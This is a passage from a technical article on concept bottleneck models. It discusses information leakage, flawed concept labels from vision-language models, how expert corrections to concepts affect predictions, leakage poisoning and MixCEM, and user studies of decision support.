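Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information that one variable gives about another, and the bar means "given". The condition fails for the cats and dogs because the species can be identified from the photograph but not from the two concepts alone. The encoder can then lower the loss by passing on the missing information in the concept values.

In the same notation, a measure of leakage is $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information the predicted values give about the answer beyond what the true concepts give. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft values remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would reduce the leakage to zero. Such quantities are easy to compute for two concepts but hard to estimate for 112 concepts from a few thousand photographs.

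Havasi and colleagues instead estimate how much of the available information the concepts hold:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

This completeness score is 0 for "fur" and "tail", and 1 for a complete set of concepts. Estimating it involves training a model with a side channel and comparing its predictions with and without the side channel's information. When the score reached 1 on the bird data, adding concepts still improved predictions made from the true concept labels. Some labels describe things that a photograph doesn't show, such as the belly colour of a bird seen from behind, so they add information that no image classifier could have used.

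A missing concept can also distort how the named ones relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, one distance rises as the other falls. If the traveller goes underground, both can fall at once, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions by comparing a CBM's concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder. In 50 simulations of each case, their score for these contradictions was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, where depth has no such effect. The score counts only differences that matter to the prediction, and a version without that weighting did not reliably separate the two cases.

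### The experiments that exposed leakage

Two workshop papers raised the problem within a year of Koh and colleagues' work. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) concluded that soft values encode unintended information, which can make the label predictor harder to interpret. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that a jointly trained model learns information about the answer before the concept layer. It concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that meets all three aims of a CBM: to be interpretable, predict well and respond to corrections.

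Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks with complete concept lists, so missing concepts could not explain the results. One was the bird task, and the other was predicting an early warning score (0 to 15) from the hospital records of 17,289 patients, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They counted how often a model got every concept right at once. The table shows the results for birds, in percent.

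| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds. With that value, the model almost never got every concept right, but it identified the species correctly about as often as with $\lambda = 0.1$. On the hospital data, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 reduced the share of examples with every concept right from 38.7% to 32.1%, while accuracy in predicting the score stayed at about 48%.

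Most individual concept values could be correct despite the figure of 0.1%. If errors were independent, a model that got each of the 112 concepts right 94% of the time would get all of them right only 0.1% of the time.

The gap between the soft and hard models is also weaker evidence of leakage than it seems. A hard model gives the label predictor only zeros and ones. The independent soft model's encoder learns only from concept labels, so training does not reward it for encoding the species, yet it scores 20 points lower on concepts than the hard model. On the bird dataset, the hard models also had a larger label predictor and trained for at least 150 passes through the data, against 60 for the soft ones. The collapse between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ is cleaner evidence, because only the weight on the concept loss changes.

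### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

An encoder can also predict a concept correctly without using the part of the image that the concept describes. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the saliency methods highlighted the leg. Both the joint and the independent model had these failures, so independent training doesn't solve the problem.

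*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found the same pattern and showed how a single map can mislead. Concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. A user who looks only at the map for "striped breast" may trust the model because the breast is highlighted, even though the same pixels also drive its predictions for brown upperparts and a short bill.

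The bird dataset gives every image of a species the same labels, which may explain much of this. An encoder can match the label for a bird's legs by recognising the species from its head, even when the legs are hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers should test CBMs on individually labelled images before concluding that the models cannot use the right pixels.

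Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced saliency maps with direct tests. They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels that fully determines it. They then ask whether changes elsewhere alter the concept's predicted value. The strictest test searches for the most damaging change:

$$\max_{x'} \; \lvert g_j(x') - g_j(x) \rvert \quad \text{where } x' = x \text{ inside the local region of concept } j$$

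A result of 0 means that nothing outside the region affects the prediction, and a result of 1 means that some change outside the region can reverse it completely. Because this search can produce images unlike any real photograph, there are two milder tests. In one, the researchers cover the region of an unrelated concept and measure how much the prediction changes. In the other, they look for a second image in the dataset with the same concept label but a very different predicted value.

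Many of the models failed, even on datasets with no spurious correlations. The masking test is the most convincing of the three. Most image classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes to an image's pixels, whether or not they use concepts. Two images with the same label can also rightly get different values, for example when one bird has fainter stripes.

A model might predict the concept "red fruit" because it detects a fruit bowl. Raman and colleagues treat this failure as separate from leakage. The predicted value may carry no hidden information about the answer, but the explanation "it contains red fruit" is still wrong, and the model will wrongly predict "red fruit" when the bowl is empty.

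### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A concept value can be exactly 0 or 1 and still have the wrong meaning. Suppose a driving model has to output "stop" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. It has one unit for each concept but is trained without concept labels. If the "red light" unit responds to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights, every answer is still correct. The answers are also correct if the "red light" unit responds to both and the "pedestrian" unit is always off.

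Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. They fully minimise the training loss, so neither the loss nor the accuracy reveals the mistake. It appears when someone reads the explanation or uses the concepts with a different rule. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light but must stop for pedestrians, so it would do the wrong thing in both cases if the two units were swapped.

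A 2025 analysis by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, cited in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), showed that CBMs trained without concept labels can learn completely misaligned concepts. Labels prevent this only if they distinguish the intended meaning from the alternatives. If every photograph of a red light also shows a stop line, the "red light" labels fit "stop line" just as well. On the bird data, a unit can match the "black wings" labels perfectly by detecting the species that were given that label, whatever colour the wings are in the photograph.

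### Remedies and what they cost

Hard concepts prevent the code in the cat and dog example, because both animals become (1, 1), but they reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete or the encoder is weak. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this drop to predicting each concept separately. For example, if an encoder gives the alternatives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, drawing them separately will produce an animal with both a quarter of the time.

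The autoregressive model predicts concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, so predicting "fur" can rule out "scales". A side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units supplements incomplete concept lists. Both changes take computing time. Based on the reported time per pass and number of passes, training with both took about 2.6 hours on the hospital data, compared with 8 minutes for a soft model, and nearly 5 hours on the bird data, compared with 53 minutes.

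Hard values can still leak information, because the pattern of errors across 112 zeros and ones can encode something extra. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a leakage score that measures unwanted information within individual concepts, where lower is better. On the bird data, a jointly trained soft model scored 4.69, a jointly trained hard model 4.31, and an independently trained hard model 3.77.

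Independent training doesn't push the encoder to leak information about the answer, because the encoder never receives a training signal from it. But it also lowers accuracy. In Havasi and colleagues' table, the independent soft model identified 72.8% of the birds, compared with 82.7% for the best joint model.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2026) makes a more general criticism of ordinary CBMs. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. The paper therefore argues that these models have no true bottleneck, which would limit the information in each unit as well as the number of units.

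Galliamov and colleagues add a limit of this kind to the loss. Their training maximises

$$I(z; \hat{c}) + I(\hat{c}; y) - \beta\, I(x; \hat{c})$$

where $z$ is the encoder's internal representation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the representation and predict the answer. The last term penalises information about the input. It can't be pushed to zero, because a value for "striped wing" has to depend on the photograph.

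On the bird data, the penalty reduced the soft joint model's leakage score from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. The quality of the concept list affected leakage more than the penalty did. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the leakage score rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it.

The gains were less consistent on the animal dataset AwA2, where one version of the penalty lowered a hard independent model's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%. A test of six values for $\beta$ was inconclusive. It is also unclear why the method works, because plain CBMs sometimes kept less information about the input than the penalised ones, the reverse of what the penalty should cause. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the noise.

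### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Label-free CBMs replace human labels with scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, so their concepts depend on the quality of those scores. Several studies from 2026 found that high accuracy is weak evidence that such concepts are right.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these models compute the concept values from the activations $h$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the class scores from the concept values with another, $W_f$. The class scores are then $W_f W_c h$, which is equivalent to a single linear classifier applied to $h$. With enough concepts, their names therefore make almost no difference to accuracy. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with terms from Roman law, and then with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", accuracy on ImageNet100, which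 has 100 classes, stayed above 85%.

With a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings reduced accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to roughly 60%. That drop makes a bad concept list easier to notice, but the model still performed far better than guessing, which gives 1% on this task.

Another proposed check needs no training. It takes the 100 highest concept scores for each image, turns them into proportions and computes their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts scored 3.66, compared with 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on the bird data, where the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

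Random concepts work because a label predictor can use them to recover the original activations. Suppose the activations are $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and two random concepts are $c_1 = h_1 + 2h_2 = 4$ and $c_2 = 3h_1 - h_2 = 5$. Solving the two equations gives $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the label predictor can work as if there were no bottleneck. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that this recovery can take far fewer concepts than there are activations, provided the activations occupy only a small part of the space available to them.

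Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts directly on synthetic images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. Each model's own label predictor was right at least 99% of the time. The researchers then replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concepts are correct. Accuracy fell to 54% with concept labels from CLIP, 78% with those from DINOv3, another pretrained image model, and 4% with those from Grounding DINO, the object detector behind VLG-CBM. The trained label predictors had learned to compensate for wrong concepts, so their high accuracy hid the errors.

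The problem is probably less severe for ordinary photographs than these figures suggest. The images show geometric shapes on a white background, whereas Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and it often failed to find the concepts.

In the same experiment, the fixed rule still reached 98% when the researchers corrupted 25% of the true labels at random, because random errors cancel out during training. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling model outputs "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept unit learns to detect water.

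Collecting concept examples from a different dataset causes a related problem. A model that learned its concepts from abstract patterns reached 100% accuracy with its own label predictor but 21% with the fixed rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues could predict such failures without concept labels for the new task. They trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and the better it did, the larger the error of the transferred concepts tended to be (correlation above 0.9).

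Debole and colleagues compared concepts from vision-language models with human labels on four datasets: rendered 3D shapes, celebrity faces, skin lesions and birds. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the concepts, counting both presence and absence. A model that marked every concept absent would score roughly 0.45.

| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
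| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| VH-CBM (CLIP), 340 labelled images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Apart from VLG-CBM on birds, the models without human labels did little better than marking every concept absent, and on skin lesions they did no better. Some final predictions were also poor. On birds, LaBo scored 0.27 on the main task, against 0.69 for the CBM with human labels. But on faces, all three models scored at least 0.98 on the main task, slightly above the 0.96 of the CBM with human labels, so these scores did not show that the concepts were wrong.

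The last row shows Debole and colleagues' own method, which needs far fewer labels than an ordinary CBM. An expert labels concepts in 340 images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process extends those labels to images with similar CLIP representations. The comparison with the fully labelled CBM is imperfect because the two use different image encoders. Still, the results suggest that a few hundred expert labels can fix much of the damage from automatic labelling.

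### The case for allowing leakage

All these remedies treat leakage as a fault, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls the evidence that leakage makes models uncorrectable or uninterpretable "at best, inconclusive". Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without leakage can't use information that its list leaves out. With an incomplete list, removing all leakage would make the model too inaccurate to be useful.

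Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to control where the leaked information goes. During training, an extra loss term measures the error in the model's answer when every concept is set to its true value. In the cat and dog example, setting "fur" and "tail" to 1 erases the information encoded in their soft values, so this term would be large. Training can reduce it only by storing that information somewhere a correction doesn't overwrite, such as in the vectors of a concept embedding model. Marcou and colleagues use the same kind of loss for their residual units. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that with this term, even models previously thought uncorrectable stay accurate and respond to corrections, while their concept predictions remain faithful to the labels.

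This is a strong argument against banning all leakage, because a strict bottleneck with nine animal concepts loses a lot of accuracy. It is a weaker defence of the explanations. A radiologist could correct "bone spur" in a leaky model and get a sensible new grade, but part of that grade would still come from information that no concept name describes. Leaked information can also mislead a model on out-of-distribution inputs, a problem known as leakage poisoning. The dispute is still open, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) revisits it.

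Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the bottleneck is for. Well-placed leakage does little harm if the aim is an accurate model that people can correct, but if an auditor needs the concepts to account for the whole decision, any leakage makes the account incomplete. Havasi and colleagues' side channel is a practical compromise, because a user can average out the unlabelled units to get a prediction based on the named concepts alone. If that prediction differs from the full one, the named concepts don't fully explain the model's answer.

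## What happens when someone corrects the model's concepts?

To correct a concept, the user picks it, replaces the model's value with the right one, and runs the label predictor again. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts, the new answer is

$$\hat{y} = f(c_S, \hat{c}_{\bar{S}})$$

where $c_S$ contains the true values of the corrected concepts and $\hat{c}_{\bar{S}}$ contains the encoder's values for all the others.

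In the earlier knee example, the encoder gave 0.9 for bone spur, 0.5 for narrowed joint space and 0.2 for sclerosis, and the predicted grade was 1.7. A radiologist who can see that the joint space is narrowed sets the second value to 1, which raises the grade to $0.1 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.3$. If the true grade is 2, both predictions are off by 0.3. A correction always makes the concept right, but it improves the predicted grade only if the label predictor responds well to the true value.

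### Raw scores and groups of concepts

The knee model's concept values are on the same scale as the concept labels, so the radiologist can type in the true value. This doesn't work for the sequential and joint bird models because their label predictors receive raw scores. A raw score of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.73, a raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and no finite score corresponds to complete certainty that a concept is present or absent.

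Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's raw score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores on the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. Suppose these percentiles are 4 and $-6$ for "black wings". A user who sees black wings then sets the score to 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98.

The stand-in is crude because some attributes occur in only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs, which puts their 95th percentile near the lowest scores of the birds that have the attribute. Koh and colleagues suspect this ad hoc choice partly explains why corrections helped these models less than the independent one. Corrections worked better on the joint model that used probabilities.

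They also corrected related bird concepts together. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate yes-or-no concepts, but a person who looks at the wing can settle both at once. Correcting only one could leave both marked as true. The 112 bird concepts form 28 such groups.

### Results with a perfect oracle

To measure the effect of corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the human with an oracle, a program that looks up the true label of any concept. On the knee data, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the oracle corrected several groups of concepts. It went through the groups in random order, so many of its corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

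Independently trained models gained the most from full correction. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others on the knee data, but it did better than them once the oracle had replaced all 10 concepts. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply, whereas the other label predictors were trained on slightly different inputs. Corrections also helped a linear label predictor less than a non-linear one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

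These results are optimistic because the oracle never misreads an x-ray. Its bird labels are also majority values for the species, which may be wrong for the bird in the photograph, though Koh and colleagues limited the bird corrections to visible parts. They take the knee result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together could outperform either alone, but say that establishing this would require careful human studies.

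### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so it makes sense to start with the concepts that matter most. One guide is the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the predicted probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when $p = 0.5$. In the knee example, it is 1 for narrowing, 0.72 for sclerosis and 0.47 for the spur, so a radiologist who checks the most uncertain concepts first would check them in that order. But sclerosis has a small weight in the label predictor. If the probabilities are accurate, checking it would change the grade by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.18 for the spur and 0.6 for narrowing. A radiologist who goes by expected change would check narrowing first, then the spur, then sclerosis.

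*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing which concepts to correct first. On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. When whole groups of concepts were corrected together, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when the most uncertain groups came first. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that harder images received more, worked better than giving every image the same number.

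On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images that experts labelled with concepts, the best rule went by expected change:

$$s_i = \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) + (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{c_i = 1}$ is the prediction if the expert finds the concept present, $\hat{y}_{c_i = 0}$ is the prediction if the expert finds it absent, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With 112 concepts, the rule takes 226 passes through the label predictor, which is still little computing time compared with the time an expert spends.

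No rule for choosing which concepts to correct was best in every case. In synthetic data, a rule based on the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer did worse than random choice when every class had distinctive concepts. When the classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts, the same rule did better than any other that a user could apply in practice.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and influence with the price of asking:

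$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, U_i + \beta\, I_i - \gamma\, q_i$$

CooP chooses which concept to ask about next by scoring each concept $i$ on three weighted quantities: the concept's entropy $U_i$, the expected change $I_i$ in the probability of the model's current prediction, and the cost $q_i$ of a label. The weights are tuned on validation data. For chest x-rays, the costs were 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard the concept is to label. CooP recomputes the scores after each answer, so different images lead to different questions.

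CooP outperformed a fixed order of questions on birds, knees and chest x-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 5-10% for five questions and its results section gives 20-25%. CooP could still be improved, since a comparison method that picked concepts using the true answers did noticeably better.

One of the paper's examples shows a problem with simulated corrections. CooP requests the wing shape of a bird with closed wings because the encoder can't infer it from the photograph. But a person couldn't see it in the photograph either. The simulated answer comes from the species' labels, which gives the model information that a real user might not have. This problem will often affect questions about the most uncertain concepts. Chauhan and colleagues did not test the method with people.

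### Letting one correction update several concepts

Each correction helps more if the model also updates related concepts. A stochastic CBM does this with its learned covariances, as in the earlier example where confirming a red breast raised the probability of red underparts. Concept realignment instead adds a small trained module that adjusts the remaining concept values after each correction. With either method, a person has to check fewer concepts when concepts tend to occur together.

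Correcting a concept to match the photograph can push the model towards the wrong species when the bird is unusual. Most black terns in the bird photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that a correction helped the model classify the terns with white underparts only if it changed the colour to black, which is wrong for those birds. A model that learned correlations between concepts from these labels would probably spread the error to other concepts. Shin and colleagues warn that the same effect would be unfair to people if the concepts included race or gender.

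### When the right value makes the answer worse

Correcting a model's concept values can also increase its error on ordinary cases. In one of Koh and colleagues' control experiments, a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$ became slightly less accurate when the oracle replaced its concept values. On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the average error of sequential and joint models, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for joint models that use raw scores when the concept list is incomplete.

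Leakage is the likely cause. As in the cat and dog example, the label predictor may rely on extra information in the concept values, and a correction overwrites it. This does more damage when the concept list is incomplete, because the true concepts can't replace the lost information. Even with every concept corrected, the error on SkinCon stayed around 29%, whereas on the bird data it fell to zero. In synthetic data with half of the concepts hidden, full correction left an error of about 13%.

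Careless corrections can introduce new errors. Some experimenters set a concept to zero if the relevant body part isn't visible, so a bird whose black wing is hidden is recorded as not having one. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

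### Training with simulated corrections

A model can learn to handle corrections if its training includes some. The simplest method is RandInt, which concept embedding models use. During training, it typically replaces each predicted concept probability with the true label a quarter of the time.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced the intervention-aware concept embedding model, or IntCEM, which simulates sequences of corrections during training. Its loss contains the usual terms for the answer and the concepts, plus a penalty for answers that are still wrong after the simulated corrections. A further term trains a policy that suggests which concept to correct next.

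Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared IntCEM with seven other designs on six image tasks. Among the existing methods, IntCEM benefited most from corrections when the test images resembled the training data. Before any correction, however, it did worse than an ordinary concept embedding model on the bird data with all 112 concepts. It identified 73.3% of the species, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary model, and its average concept AUC was 84.3, compared with 89.6. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 50. Sampling the corrections also slowed training, from about 30 to 54 seconds per pass through the data.

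This can still be worthwhile if an expert checks every case. If most predictions go unchecked, the ordinary model is the better choice on these figures.

### Leakage poisoning

An expert's help is most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, such as a noisy x-ray that a person can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether corrections work on such inputs. They trained models on clean images, then added noise to the test images by changing up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum.

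The table gives the percentage accuracy of two models on the bird task with all 112 concepts. One is a plain CBM, and the other is a hybrid post-hoc CBM. Researchers build a post-hoc CBM from a trained standard network by finding a direction for each concept and fitting a linear layer on top. The hybrid version adds a side channel.

| Concept groups corrected | Plain CBM, clean | Plain CBM, noisy | Side channel, clean | Side channel, noisy |
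|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 95.4 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

Noise greatly reduces both models' accuracy. Correcting the concepts fully restores the plain CBM's accuracy, but the post-hoc CBM with a side channel reaches only 50.3% on noisy photographs even when every concept is right. Without the side channel, it reached 83.5% on clean photographs and 83.8% on noisy ones after full correction. The side channel thus added almost 5 points on clean photographs but lowered accuracy by more than 33 points on noisy ones. The 50.3% figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points over three training runs, but the gap is much larger than that.

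Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. A correction replaces the concept values but doesn't change the side channel, where noise can produce values unlike any in the training data. The label predictor then combines correct concepts with misleading information from the side channel.

The same thing happens in a concept embedding model, although it has no side channel. In the earlier example, confirming a bone spur gave the label predictor the vector $(2, 1)$. But the network computes that vector from the x-ray, and on a noisy x-ray the vector for "present" might be $(-3, 5)$. Setting the probability to 1 selects the "present" vector but doesn't correct its values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for clean and noisy images and found that the two sets remained separate even after they corrected every concept.

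The plain CBM's recovery is unsurprising given its design. Once the user has replaced every value, the label predictor receives nothing from the photograph, so noise can't affect the answer. The result also depends on a complete list of concepts and a user who can identify all of them in a noisy picture. The rows for partial correction are more informative. With 40% of the groups corrected, the plain CBM identified 77.6% of the noisy birds, compared with 18.7% for the model with the side channel.

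Allowing leakage lets extra information make up for an incomplete concept list, but that information can make corrections useless when the input is out-of-distribution.

### How MixCEM limits the damage

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that uses the extra information only when it seems reliable. Their Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, or MixCEM, splits each concept vector in two. A global embedding is the same for every input and represents what the concept generally implies. A residual, computed from the particular input, carries everything else. For each concept, the model combines them as

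$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

where $\bar{c}_i^{\pm}$ are the global embeddings for "present" and "absent", $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ are the residuals, and $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability. The factor in front of the residual works as a gate. It relies on a pattern in the data: the noisy bird photographs gave much more uncertain concept predictions than the clean ones.

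Suppose the global embedding for "spur present" is $(2, 1)$ and the residual is $(1, -1)$. On a clear x-ray with $\hat{p} = 0.95$, the gate keeps about 71% of the residual, and the vector becomes $(2.71, 0.29)$. On a noisy x-ray with $\hat{p} = 0.6$, the gate keeps only about 3%, and the vector becomes $(2.03, 0.97)$. When a radiologist confirms the spur on the noisy x-ray, the label predictor therefore receives nearly the global embedding, which is the same for every knee with a spur.

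The model then mixes the two vectors as an ordinary concept embedding model does. A correction changes the probability used in this mixing step, but the gate still uses the model's original uncertainty. If the gate used the corrected probability, every correction would open it fully and let the poisoned residual through.

MixCEM's training loss has three terms:

$$L_Y\big(y, f(\hat{c})\big) + \lambda_c\, L_C(c, \hat{p}) + \lambda_p\, L_Y\big(y, f(\bar{c})\big)$$

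The first two are the usual losses on the answer and the concepts. For the last one, $\bar{c}$ contains only global embeddings, selected by the true concept labels, as if a user had corrected every concept and the gate had closed completely. This forces the global embeddings to be useful on their own. Training also drops residuals at random, so the label predictor learns to work without them. A final step adjusts the concept probabilities on validation data so they reflect the model's uncertainty more closely.

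On clean images, MixCEM lost little accuracy. With 22 bird concepts and no corrections, it identified the species in 74.5% of images, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model and 56.5% for the plain CBM. With corrections, it did at least as well as IntCEM, without needing IntCEM's sampled sequences.

The larger gains came from correcting concepts on shifted images. On the animal task with nine concepts and noisy images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48% and on IntCEM by up to about 41%. When they instead shrank the images to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points ahead of both after full correction. It also beat IntCEM by about 7 points of AUC in a test where models trained to add handwritten digits had to add photographed house numbers.

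Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared the models with an absolute minimum. A user who has corrected five concepts could ignore the image and predict from those five values alone, so a good model should never do worse than that. The researchers estimated this minimum with a separate network that receives only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, MixCEM was the only model designed for incomplete concept lists that usually stayed near or above the minimum. The exceptions were a dataset with concept labels from CLIP and, briefly, one of celebrity faces.

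Noise is still a problem for MixCEM. With 5% noise and 22 bird concepts, it identified the species correctly 29.7% of the time without corrections, which is better than the concept embedding model's 24.1% but too low for unsupervised use. When the list of concepts is incomplete, corrections don't always raise its accuracy on noisy images to the level it reaches on clean ones. If noise makes a concept unreadable, the expert can't correct it. Some poisoned information may also still get through.

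The gate can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. It reduces the residual only when the model is unsure about a concept, and networks can be confidently wrong on such inputs. If a misleading image gives a concept probability of 0.95, about 71% of the residual gets through, whatever it contains. The adjustment on validation data offers limited protection, because those images come from the same distribution as the training data.

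A model can also respond well to corrections when its own concept predictions are wrong. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set the weight on the concept loss to zero, so that nothing directly trained MixCEM to predict the concepts, its accuracy still rose sharply with corrections. This happened because the last term of the loss trains the label predictor on true concepts even when the encoder's predictions are poor. Even if corrections work well, users therefore still need to check the concept values that nobody has corrected.

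## Do people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck?

Experiments in which an oracle supplies the correct concept values show how much corrections could help. Measuring how much they help in practice requires a study with people, because a radiologist may overlook a wrong value for "bone spur" or never correct any values. She also makes the final decision, which may differ from the model's.

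If doctors diagnose better with a CBM than alone, the whole gain may come from the predicted label, which a standard model could supply just as well. To separate the effects of the label, the concepts and the ability to edit them, a study needs four groups: one with no support, one with the label only, one with the label and fixed concepts, and one with the label and editable concepts. The difference between the second and third groups measures the value of seeing the concepts, and the difference between the third and fourth measures the value of being able to change them.

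### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies of this kind. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to.

The tasks differ in how familiar they are and how objective their concepts are. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but few know the sparrow species. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, while anyone can check a photograph for a "striped chest". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 74% of the time on the emails and 90% on the birds.

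Each model used six concepts to keep participants' mental effort low. The screen showed each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. Participants with editable concepts could click a box to switch the concept on or off. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a person who always accepted its label would score 80%.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
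|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy over working alone. ("Significant" means p < .05 after correction for multiple comparisons, so a gap that large would be unlikely if there were no real difference.) On sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group (p = .016 for fixed concepts and .005 for editable ones), but the label-only group did not do significantly better (p = .512).

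Neither group with concepts differed significantly from the label-only group in either study, so the results don't show that the concepts made the difference on sparrows. Even the best groups scored only about 3 points more than they would have by always accepting the model's label.

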